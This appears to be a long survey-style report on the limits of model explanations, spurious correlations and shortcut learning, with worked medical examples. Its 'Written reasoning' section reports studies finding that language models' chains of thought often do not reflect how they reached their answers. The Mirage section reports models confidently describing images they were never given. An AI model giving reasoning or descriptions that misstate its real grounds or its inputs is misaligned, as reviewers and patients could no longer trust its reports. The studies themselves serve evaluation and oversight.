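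When the image contained the tag, the saliency maps of faulty models highlighted it, but those of sound models tended to as well. On the bone-age task, the similarity between a sound model's map and a map showing only the tag averaged between 0.46 and 0.61, on a scale where two unrelated images score close to zero. The blur was hard to detect even for someone looking for it. On images without any mark, which are all an unsuspecting auditor would have, the maps gave no clear sign that anything was wrong.

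The study then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among people who weren't warned about spurious signals, those who saw only the faulty model's predictions gave it a median of 4, and those who also saw explanations gave it 3, whichever of the three kinds they saw. The explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. The only group with a median of 2 had been told about the possible signals and used TCAV, a method that measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names.

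Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, suspected that explanations contained signs of a faulty network that people couldn't see. For each artificial mark, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks on pictures of simple shapes, then trained a classifier to tell from one explanation which kind of network had produced it. On networks it had not seen before, the classifier was right 72 to 83 per cent of the time with heatmaps and 80 to 89 per cent with influential training examples, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It was often right even on pictures without the mark.

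This result shows that the explanations contain some information. But it helps an auditor less than it seems to, because the classifier learned from 70 networks with the fault and 70 without it, and anyone who can build those networks already knows what the fault is.

### What an attribution leaves undetermined

Bilodeau and colleagues proved in a 2024 *PNAS* paper that a large class of attribution methods can be useless for predicting how a model responds to changes. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the credits it assigns to features add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over a baseline population. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of single features, each feature's credit depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and the SHAP form of Shapley values meet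 both conditions.

Suppose an applicant wants to know whether a higher income would raise or lower her score. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- Income can vary continuously around her case, and the baseline includes incomes outside the small range she is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that behave in either way within that range and consist of straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

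Now take any rule that reads the attribution and decides whether the score falls with income. Its sensitivity is the probability that it correctly reports a fall, and its specificity the probability that it correctly reports none, each taken for the model on which it does worst. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is what a coin achieves. A rule that catches falling scores at least 90 per cent of the time must, for some models with rising scores, raise a false alarm about 90 per cent of the time.

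When income is the only feature, for example, completeness fixes its credit as the applicant's score minus the average score. Two models that both give her 0.6 and average 0.4 over the population therefore both credit income with 0.2. Yet one model's score can rise with income near hers while the other's falls, as long as their scores for much richer or poorer people keep the averages equal. The attribution mixes the model's behavior at incomes near hers with its behavior at incomes far from hers, and nobody can separate the two afterwards.

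This is a worst case, and real training might not produce such awkward functions. So Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, and compared the attributions for individual features with what happened when they changed those features. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables, as one might expect of methods that look only at the neighbourhood of the case. All the methods were close to guessing on images, but the experiment treated each pixel as a separate feature, and few auditors need explanations at that level.

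The theorem doesn't apply to models that are simple enough. For a linear scorecard, all these methods recover the model's behaviour exactly. For complicated models, an auditor can instead change the feature and rerun the model. Suppose the output can never change by more than L times the change in the input, and the auditor wants to detect an effect of size ε somewhere within a range δ. After n random trials, the chance of detecting it is 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n, with no false alarms. With L = 1, a 1 per cent effect and a 5 per cent range, five trials give a 92 per cent chance. Checking ten pixels jointly takes about 20,000 trials, and the number grows exponentially with the number of pixels. An auditor with a specific question should probably test the model directly and skip the attribution.

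Retraining a model can also change how an explanation ranks its features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) considers two correlated features, such as income and debt-to-income ratio. Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce equally good models, one relying mainly on income and the other on the ratio. A ranking faithful to each model must therefore change between them. A ranking that stays the same either is wrong about one of the models or leaves the pair unranked. No ranking can therefore be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" now means that it ranks every feature. A computer has checked the proof, and in a survey of 77 public datasets, 68 per cent showed unstable rankings.

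The proposed remedy is to average the attributions of 25 or more retrained models and report ties. That suits a researcher who wants to know which features matter in general. But a refused applicant faces one model, and an explanation of that model can still be right even if a different seed would have led to a different explanation. Still, a lender that retrains every month could give her a different main reason each time for the same application, and advice based on the first reason would then be of little use to her.

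People who control a model or its inputs can also manipulate many of these explanations.

### Written reasoning

Language models now commonly write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike a LIME explanation or a saliency map, it comes from the model itself, and because it precedes the answer, the answer may depend on it. It may also be a plausible account that does not reflect how the model reached the answer.

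Testers can check whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by altering the text. If a model writes that the left lung contains fluid, a tester can change this to say that the lung is clear and let the model finish. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on that step. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), which traces the method to work by Lanham and colleagues, warns of a confound in medical models that read both images and text. Such models tend to follow whatever text they are given, so a changed answer may show only this tendency, which the tester has to measure separately.

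In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) altered the text and images given to six vision-language models with questions about chest X-rays. They scored the models' written explanations for clinical fidelity, causal attribution (whether the explanation credits what influenced the answer) and whether the confidence expressed was warranted. Some open-source models answered as accurately as the proprietary ones, but the proprietary models scored 25.0 per cent on attribution and the open-source models 1.4 per cent. Fidelity scores were closer, at 36.1 per cent for the proprietary models and 31.7 per cent for the open-source ones. Explanations could mention a planted cue without being properly grounded, and cues in the text shifted the explanations more than cues in the image.

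Four radiologists checked the scoring. They agreed with it closely on attribution, moderately on fidelity and hardly at all on confidence, so the confidence scores deserve little weight. The study covers one medical task, and its models are older than the best ones at the end of 2026, whose rates may be quite different. Still, it is a clear reason not to infer from a run of correct answers that the reasons given for them are the real ones.

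A reviewer can check a model's unfaithful reasoning against the law and the X-ray, just as they could check an official's invented reasons, but can't assume that the model will decide the next case on the same grounds. Attempts to detect a model's real grounds from its internal activity provide a different kind of evidence.

### From the model to the world

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even if an auditor had a reliable model and a faithful explanation of it, this would not show that the model has captured the structure of the phenomenon, meaning its causes and mechanisms. Reliability is how well the model's outputs match outcomes in the world, and faithfulness is how well the explanation matches the model. Neither tests whether the model matches how the phenomenon works, so improving them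 doesn't help show that it does.

The argument draws on three cases. In the first, a model that detects Covid-19 in chest X-rays relies partly on the markers that label left and right, and a saliency map accurately highlights them. But the map would highlight a patch of diseased lung in the same way, so a person has to know what radiologists look for to recognize the fault. This fault at least shows up in use, because the model did much worse at new hospitals.

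In the second case, the spurious feature is the patient's position during the X-ray, which correlates with the disease in every population that anyone can test. A model that relies on position and a model that detects the disease therefore give identical predictions on all available data, so testing on that data can't distinguish them. A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would, but by assumption the data include no such patient. To get such a case, someone has to edit an image or find a ward that positions everyone alike, which requires some knowledge of the disease or the ward.

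The third case involves no spurious feature. Two models match the world on every possible input, but only one reaches its outputs by the same process as the world. Similarly, a program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time always gives the same output as one that computes n(n + 1)/2. A scientist who happens to have the model with the right structure will believe something true when she reads its explanation, but her evidence would have been just as good if she had been given the other model.

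Oh and Jin accept that a model constrained from the start by causal assumptions can yield explanations that describe the world. The knowledge in those explanations comes from the person who chose the constraints, and it is limited to what the constraints specify.

The argument seems right, but it's narrower than a general case against opaque models. Oh and Jin accept that a good record can justify believing a prediction, and that a faithful explanation can suggest hypotheses worth testing when other evidence supports them. The refused applicant mostly wants to know what the model did, and a faithful explanation is enough for that. The argument matters when a doctor takes a highlighted region as a sign of disease, or when a lender infers that a feature credited with much of the prediction causes default. The example of the patients' posture also matters for prediction, because a correlation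 that held everywhere last year may break next year.

### Models readable by design

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use models people can read, rather than opaque models with separate explanations. An explanation can't match the original model perfectly, she says, because then it could replace the model. If it agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent of cases, and nobody knows which those are. Even when its outputs match the model's, it may calculate them differently. ProPublica's analysis of the risk tool COMPAS fitted a simple formula that included race, and accused the tool of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history, and that a readable model would have shown whether it does.

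Her main example of an alternative is a list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data on arrestees in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- someone with more than three prior offences,

and otherwise predicts none. On the Florida data its rates of correct and mistaken predictions were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Length has a cost of its own. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. A judge can also see at once that the rules ignore the seriousness of the current charge, as COMPAS does too, and can take it into account.

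CORELS searches for the list that minimises the share of training cases it gets wrong plus λ times the number of rules. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule must remove at least one percentage point of error to be worth adding. The possible lists are far too numerous to try them all, but mathematical shortcuts let the algorithm find the best one for the Florida data in under a minute. A related method produces scorecards that add or subtract a point for each of a few facts, such as being 40 or older, and convert the total into a risk.

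Rudin reports that for tables of meaningful features, readable models are often as accurate as opaque ones, or nearly so. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest on explaining black boxes, the readable models performed as well as the opaque ones. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset varied by at most 1 per cent. Being able to read the results led the team to errors in the data, and correcting them helped much more than changing the algorithm. Rudin's explanation is that finite data usually permit many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and a large and varied collection of them probably includes a simple one. The same multiplicity makes feature rankings unstable in the work of Caraker and colleagues, but it makes a readable model easier to find.

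All of this evidence dates from 2019 or earlier, much of it comes from Rudin's own projects, and it is strongest for tabular data. For images, she describes networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and add up the similarities to classify the picture. They were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on, though harder to train. The comparison is part of the computation, so it does explain part of how the network reached its decision. But the network also learns what counts as similar, and a viewer may not be able to tell whether it matched the shape of the head or the lighting.

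Rudin's examples don't include a model that writes text or performs thousands of tasks, and her evidence doesn't suggest that a short list of rules could replace one. Even where readable models are possible, building them takes computing time and people who know the field, and a company that sells individual predictions may see no profit in a formula its customers can copy.

Readability also doesn't guarantee that anyone notices a fault. Rudin describes a network that picked up on the word "portable" in X-rays, which indicates the type of machine. She claims the problem would never have gone unnoticed with a readable model, or even an explained one. The experiment with 200 participants gives reason to doubt that an explanation would have been enough. The claim is much more plausible for a short list of rules, since "portable" would have to appear in the list as a condition.

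She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. A hospital or court would then at least know how much accuracy, if any, it gained by using an opaque model, and readable models would be tested in fields where nobody has yet tried to build one.

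## Spurious correlation: what it is and why training produces it

The network in Rudin's example used the word "portable" on X-rays to help predict illness. The word is predictive because staff wheel portable machines to patients who can't walk to the radiology department, and these patients tend to be sicker. Most people would call this a spurious correlation, but researchers use that term for coincidences, for correlations without a causal link, and for correlations that hold in one place and fail in another. An ordinary test on held-out data can detect some of these but not others.

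### Coincidence, common cause and instability

Two quantities can match by accident in a finite set of data. Suppose a researcher has the records of 20 patients and a million yes-or-no features, each as random as a coin toss and unrelated to the diagnosis. Each feature has a 1 in 2^20 chance, or about one in a million, of matching the diagnosis in all 20 patients, so the researcher can expect to find about one perfect predictor.

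In *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, Calude and Longo (2016) use theorems about unavoidable order to argue that large databases must contain arbitrary regularities. For example, the string 01100110 has no three equal digits that are equally spaced, but adding a ninth digit always creates such a pattern: a 0 gives 0s at positions 1, 5 and 9, and a 1 gives 1s at positions 3, 6 and 9. Every string of nine binary digits contains such a pattern, and long enough strings contain patterns of any chosen length, whatever produced them. Calude and Longo call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database. They conclude that most correlations in very large databases are spurious, because nearly all long strings are random in the sense that no program can compress them much.

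They make a good case against the idea that mining big data can replace scientific theory, but their argument is much weaker against a classifier tested on new cases. The perfect predictor among the million random features will match the diagnosis in only about half of the next 20 patients, so a held-out test will expose it unless the developer has used the same test data many times.

Calude and Longo also argue that complicated systems take too long to return to an earlier state for past data to be a reliable guide. If 100 numbered balls start in one urn and one randomly chosen ball changes urns every second, they will all be back in the first urn after about 2^100 seconds on average, roughly three trillion times the age of the universe. But few predictions need the whole state to recur. For example, the share of balls in the first urn soon settles near one half, so it can be predicted without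 the full arrangement ever repeating.

Statisticians mostly use "spurious" to describe a correlation without a causal link, which often arises because a third variable affects both quantities. Bell and Wang give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night, which both depend on the phase of the moon. Holding back the tide would not darken the sky, so the correlation is spurious in this sense. The correlation is also very stable, so a model could predict tides fairly well from moonlight.

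The causal definition doesn't separate good evidence from bad in the X-ray case either. Pneumonia causes both the shadow on the lung and the staff's decision to fetch the portable scanner, and neither causes pneumonia. But the shadow depends on the patient's body, while the use of the scanner depends on a hospital's working habits, which vary from place to place. Of the 287 machine-learning papers that Bell and Wang reviewed, only 12 used a causal definition, while 126 used one based on whether a correlation generalises to new data.

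In this last sense, a spurious correlation is real but doesn't carry over to where people use the model. Each setting, such as a hospital or a year, is an environment e, and P_e(y | a) is the probability of label y among cases in e that have feature a. The correlation between a and y is spurious if P_e(y | a) changes between the environment that supplied the training data and the one where people use the model. A held-out test can't detect this change because its cases come from the training environment.

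### Two hospitals

Suppose a hospital trains a model on 500 ill and 500 healthy patients. Staff used a portable scanner for 450 of the ill patients and 50 of the healthy ones, and a fixed scanner for the rest. The rule "portable means ill" classifies 450 ill and 450 healthy patients correctly, so it is 90 per cent accurate. A lung sign appears in 80 per cent of the ill patients and 10 per cent of the healthy ones. The rule "sign means ill" classifies 400 ill and 450 healthy patients correctly, so it is 85 per cent accurate.

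A model can use both features. Assume that scanner and sign are independent given the diagnosis. This means that among ill patients, the sign is equally common on both scanners, and the same is true among healthy patients. The patients then divide as follows.

| Scanner | Lung sign | Ill | Healthy | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable | Present | 360 | 5 | Ill |
| Portable | Absent | 90 | 45 | Ill |
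| Fixed | Present | 40 | 45 | Healthy |
| Fixed | Absent | 10 | 405 | Healthy |

Whenever the scanner and the sign conflict, the best guess follows the scanner. The most accurate rule that uses both features therefore gives every patient the same diagnosis as the scanner rule, and is also 90 per cent accurate. The sign can still affect the model's confidence, since a patient with a portable scan has a 99 per cent chance of being ill if the sign is present and a 67 per cent chance if it is absent. A training procedure that minimises errors on these data will produce a model that diagnoses patients by their scanner.

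In a held-out test at the same hospital, the scanner rule will be about 90 per cent accurate, so a developer who compares the two simple rules will choose it. Suppose the model is then used at a second hospital, where staff use the portable scanner for half of the ill patients and half of the healthy ones. The scanner rule now classifies 250 of the 500 patients in each group correctly, or 50 per cent, which is no better than chance. The sign rule stays at 85 per cent. In the notation above, P(ill | portable) falls from 0.9 to 0.5, while P(ill | sign) is 0.89 at both hospitals.

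This comparison works because half of the patients at each hospital are ill. If only 100 of 1,000 people in a screening programme are ill, 80 ill and 90 healthy people will have the sign, and P(ill | sign) drops to 0.47, although the sign is no less reliable. An auditor can distinguish a change in how common the illness is from a change in how reliable a feature is by checking how often the feature occurs among the ill and among the healthy. The sign occurs in 80 per cent of the ill and 10 per cent of the healthy everywhere, but the portable scanner is used for 90 per cent of the ill and 10 per cent of the healthy at the first hospital and for 50 per cent of both groups at the second.

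The first hospital could have found the fault in its own records by measuring worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the subgroup of cases where it does worst. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of spurious correlations, forms the groups by combining each label with each value of the spurious attribute. Here that gives four groups, ill and healthy patients on each type of scanner. The scanner rule is right about every ill patient with a portable scan and every healthy patient with a fixed one, and wrong about everybody else. Its worst-group accuracy is therefore 0 per cent at both hospitals, compared with 80 per cent for the sign rule.

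At the first hospital only 100 of the 1,000 patients belong to the groups where the scanner rule fails, so they hardly affect the average. An auditor who sorts the patients by scanner will find them at once. But the auditor can't do this if nobody recorded which scanner was used, and won't think of it if nobody suspects it matters. If the hospital had used the portable scanner for every ill patient and no healthy one, there would be no such patients to find.

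Relying on the scanner helps at the first hospital, so a developer who removes all information about it loses 5 percentage points there but gains 35 at the second. If the developer has only the first hospital's data and nobody asks about other hospitals, the developer will see only the loss, which is a reason to keep the scanner information. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off of this kind for certain regression models, in which relying on a spurious feature can improve performance on the training distribution.

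### Simple features and memorised exceptions

Training often settles on a spurious feature even when using that feature would not improve accuracy. One reason is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to fit simple patterns over complicated ones. For example, a printed mark looks much the same on every X-ray, whereas a sign of lung disease varies in shape, size and position. Researchers have had trouble defining exactly what makes a feature simple, but the effect of one factor, signal strength, is easy to calculate.

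Suppose a model computes w1·x1 + w2·x2 and should output +1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones. The scanner mark x1 is a strong signal, +3 or −3, and the lung sign x2 is a weak one, +1 or −1. In the training data, both always have the same sign as the correct output. The weights start at zero, and each training step changes a weight in proportion to the size of its feature, so w1 grows three times as fast as w2. With a squared-error loss, training ends when the outputs are exactly right, at w1 = 0.3 and w2 = 0.1.

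The scanner mark now supplies 0.9 of the output and the lung sign 0.1. For an ill patient on a fixed scanner, the output is −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8, so the model classifies the patient as healthy. The weights w1 = 0 and w2 = 1 would have fitted the training data just as well and diagnosed this patient correctly, but this training procedure does not lead to them.

Large models have enough parameters to fit every training example, including the exceptions to whatever general rule they use. At the first hospital, a model that relies on the scanner has to memorise 100 exceptions, while one that relies on the lung sign has to memorise 150. Training therefore favours relying on the scanner if it favours solutions that memorise less.

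Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) proposed this explanation in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, after experiments with two sets of images. In one, networks classified celebrities as blond or not, and gender was the spurious attribute, because blond men were the smallest group. They weighted the training examples to make all four combinations of hair colour and gender count equally. The smallest network misclassified 25.6 per cent of the test images in its worst group. The largest networks made no errors in training but misclassified more than 60 per cent of the test images in their worst group, although their average error was lower than the smallest network's.

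The hospital example shows why the weighting helps only small models. If each of the four groups counts for a quarter, the scanner rule has a weighted error of 50 per cent and the sign rule 15 per cent, so a small model will do better with the sign. The weighting does not help a model large enough to get every training case right, because such a model has no errors to weight.

Sagawa and colleagues also proved a version of their explanation for a linear model with many extra inputs of pure noise, which it can use to memorise individual cases. Of all the solutions that separate the training cases by a set margin, training finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, and every memorised case adds to that sum. The sum grows with the number of exceptions if the model relies on the spurious feature, but with the total number of cases if it relies on a noisy genuine feature. Under the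 theorem's conditions, a large enough model misclassifies at least two thirds of the group it does worst on.

Those conditions are extreme, because they require at least 2,000 ordinary cases for every exception. In simulations, making all groups the same size removed the harm, and large models then did better on the worst group than small ones. Without the weighting, models of every size did badly on the worst group. So a correction that works for a small model can fail for a large one because of its size, but large models are not more prone to spurious correlation in general.

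### Equally accurate models that differ in use

In the two-hospital example, the most accurate model for the first hospital relies on the scanner, so every successful training run will produce a model that fails in the same way at the second hospital. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure and argue that many failures come from underspecification instead. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data. These models may behave very differently elsewhere, and the procedure has no information to choose between them.

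One of their illustrations is a simple model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the rate β at which an infected person infects others and the number of days D that an infection lasts. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and the data determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.45 with D = 4 both give a rate of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early weeks equally well. But if the epidemic runs its course, the model predicts that about 30 per cent of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and about 12 per cent in the second.

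To look for the same problem in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier with the same code and data, changing only the random seed. On ordinary held-out pictures, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures poorly predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones. A larger classifier, first trained on another, bigger collection of images, averaged 55.5 per cent on the pixelated versions. Its copies varied less, but the spread was still several times that on ordinary pictures.

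Applied models showed the same pattern. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease differed more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the ordinary test. The same study included 100 versions of a language model trained to judge how similar two sentences are. All scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the test, but their associations between occupations and gender matched American employment statistics to very different degrees, with correlations from 0.3 to 0.7.

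Underspecification is in one respect easier to fix than a structural failure, because some of the equally accurate models may already rely on the right features, and choosing one of them need not reduce accuracy on the original population. But underspecification also limits how long an audit stays valid. If a company retrains its model with the same code and data, the new model may have the same held-out accuracy and still fail a test that the old one passed.

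### Semantic grounding

Some critics think the problem goes deeper than the choice of features, because a system that learns statistical associations never connects its outputs with the things they are supposed to be about. Semantic grounding is a link between what a model responds to and the thing its label names. The output "ill" is grounded if it depends on the illness or its effects on the body, but not if it depends on the scanner.

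The word "grounding" comes from a debate about symbols. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the meanings of symbols in a formal system could belong to the system itself, instead of being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Harnad compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese, so that each definition leads to more words and never to the things they name.

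Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, make a similar argument that a language model trained only on linguistic form cannot, even in principle, learn meaning, which they define as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps a telegraph cable between two stranded English speakers, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers in their place. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when someone asked how to build a coconut catapult, because it has never encountered the objects involved. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that language models now often answer such questions plausibly, but also ask whether the octopus's messages would mean anything if it never gave itself away.

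Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model's internal state can refer to something in the world if it carries information about that thing, perhaps indirectly, and training preserved the state because it carries that information. A camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Text meets the first condition because people who live in the world wrote it. In a later summary, they explain that the second is easiest to meet when developers train a model further to give factually accurate answers, since success then depends on how the world is.

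Others reject this account. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* holds that words have meaning only if a speaker's intentions fix it, and that language models lack the right kind of intentions. In a comment on the summary, Wolfgang Stegemann objects that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that a more complicated causal chain would not change this. Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, also maintains that the problem is unsolved.

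The dispute is mostly about text and understanding, and it gives little support to the claim that statistical learners lack semantic grounding in principle. Harnad himself proposed connecting symbols to sensory representations of objects, and he thought neural networks were well suited to supply these. An X-ray classifier takes in images of patients, so it isn't limited to relating symbols to other symbols. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) restates the problem for systems whose representations are linked to one another by statistical associations "but not to physical or experiential referents in the world". That description does not establish whether a particular trained model has such links.

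The two hospitals provide a counterexample to the general claim. If the developer trains the same algorithm at the second hospital, where the scanner does not predict the diagnosis, the most accurate rule uses the lung sign. The method is just as statistical as before, but the resulting model responds to an effect of the disease on the body. The sign is still only a correlate, since 10 per cent of healthy people have it, but radiologists depend on it too.

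An auditor also can't use Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory of representation to settle whether a model diagnoses patients by their lungs or by the scanner used. At the first hospital, the scanner detector carries information about illness, and training preserved the detector because this information led to correct diagnoses. It arguably meets both of their conditions, so the model could count as representing illness at the first hospital and misrepresenting it at the second. A theory of representation has to allow for mistakes, so this isn't a flaw in theirs. But a model could refer to illness in their sense and still diagnose patients by the scanner. An auditor can test for this by changing the scanner mark while keeping the lungs the same, then doing the reverse, and seeing which change affects the output.

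### Spurious relative to a purpose

A further objection is that no correlation is spurious in itself. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for researchers, defines spurious correlations as features that predict the target but have "no semantic meaning". But the type of scanner has a meaning, because it shows that somebody judged the patient too ill to move. That makes it useful to a manager at the first hospital forecasting tonight's demand for beds, but not to a doctor who wants a diagnosis, since the model would only be repeating a colleague's judgment. D'Amour and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a model for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions.

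Bell and Wang conclude that calling a correlation spurious usually reflects what the developer or user wants, and seldom a property of the data. They cite researchers who treated flowers as spurious for recognising insects because a flower is not part of an insect. That makes sense if the task is to recognise the animal's body, but a naturalist in the field might reasonably use the plant as a clue.

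Whether a correlation counts as spurious also depends on the choice of environments. Bell and Wang point out that no model can generalise to every possible distribution, and that requiring it to would make all correlations spurious. Even the lung sign would fail at a hospital where many patients have a different disease that produces the same sign. Calude and Longo's definition avoids these choices by counting as spurious only the patterns that random data would also contain, so it doesn't cover the scanner.

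The objection is right about the word "spurious", but the fault is still not a matter of opinion. Once somebody specifies that the model should diagnose this disease at both hospitals, the scanner rule's accuracy at the second hospital is 50 per cent, whatever anyone intended. An auditor therefore can't check a developer's claim that a model is free of spurious correlations unless the developer also says for which task and in which hospitals.

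## Experiments that show models deciding on the wrong evidence

The hospital example, in which patients were diagnosed by which scanner was used, was hypothetical, but researchers have found real models that behave in much the same way. Ordinary held-out tests rarely exposed the problem. Researchers had to test the models on a new population, or change one piece of evidence while keeping the rest the same, and check whether the answers changed as they should.

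### Early cases, 2015 to 2021

In the 1990s, American researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned readable rules, including a rule that asthma lowers the risk. The records contained this pattern because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment brought their death rate below average. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent home the people who most needed that treatment.

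Caruana and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, went back to the records of 14,199 patients and fitted a model that graphs the effect of each feature. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. The most accurate model in the original project was a neural network, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for a simpler statistical formula. AUC is the chance that a model gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random survivor, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers decided not to use the network on patients because nobody could check what else it had learned.

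*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health. About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent of the others. The network's AUC was 0.931 on held-out images from these two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. A second network identified which of the two sources an X-ray came from more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Because pneumonia was so much more common in the Mount Sinai images, ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Much of the pneumonia network's score could therefore have come from recognising the hospital, though these results don't prove that it did.

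Early in the pandemic, developers of Covid-19 detectors often took positive X-rays from one collection and negative ones from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a detector. Its AUC was above 0.99 on held-out images from the same collections but about 0.7 on images from elsewhere. They traced part of its performance to printed markers and the position of the patient's shoulders.

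Language models had a similar problem. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied models that judge whether one sentence implies another. In a standard training set, when the first sentence contained every word of the second, the correct answer was "yes" for 2,158 pairs and "no" for 261. BERT, then a leading language model, scored about 84 per cent on the ordinary test. McCoy and colleagues then wrote new pairs in which word overlap gives the wrong answer half the time. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". On the new pairs, BERT was nearly always right when overlap gave the right answer, but scored far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing when it didn't.

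### Questions without their pictures

Vision-language models take in images and text, and developers usually test them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions about images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models such questions without the images.

In the first test, researchers sent models 200 questions from 20 subject areas without any image and without mentioning that one was missing. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants described a nonexistent image with no sign of doubt more than 60 per cent of the time on average. When asked for the number on a car, Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate. When asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90 and 100 per cent for most models.

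The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose patients from five kinds of medical image, 200 times for each kind, with a prompt that falsely said an image was attached. Its answers were skewed towards disease, including heart attacks and melanoma. Because of the false statement in the prompt, the result shows more about what might happen when an upload fails inside a hospital's software than about what happens when a user forgets to attach a file.

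The next experiment tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, three of them medical. The models answered every question with and without its images or video. Without the images or video, they kept on average 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy. The figure for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99 per cent, with the medical ones towards the top of that range.

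Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5, a language model with 3 billion parameters that cannot process images, to answer questions about chest X-rays. They used 100,000 questions from the public part of ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice set, with the images removed. On the held-out questions, the model beat all the large multimodal models and outscored the radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average.

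### Faults in the benchmark and faults in the model

Qwen had been trained on 100,000 questions by the benchmark's makers, which the radiologists had not studied, so it could learn which answers tend to go with which wordings. Because it beat the radiologists without the images, the benchmark doesn't measure how well anyone reads X-rays. But the result doesn't show how GPT-5.1 answers when given the X-ray.

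Part of the accuracy that a model keeps without images comes from lucky guesses. If a model scores 60 per cent on five-option questions with images, random guessing would give it 20 per cent, a third of that score. The share kept also varies more between models than the average suggests. For three of the benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues publish the number of questions that each of three models got right without images. Based on these counts, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 63 to 75 per cent of their accuracy, but Gemini 3 Pro kept only 47 to 55 per cent.

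Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. In a microscopy benchmark, this left 240 of 1,042 questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 15.4 per cent, which is below random guessing. The fall is weaker evidence than it looks, because the procedure also deletes questions that models answered correctly by luck. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on an average of 49 per cent of questions (1 − 0.8³), even if the wording contained no clues. The remaining questions are disproportionately ones whose text misleads the models. Asadi and colleagues therefore use the new scores only to compare the models whose answers determined which questions were deleted.

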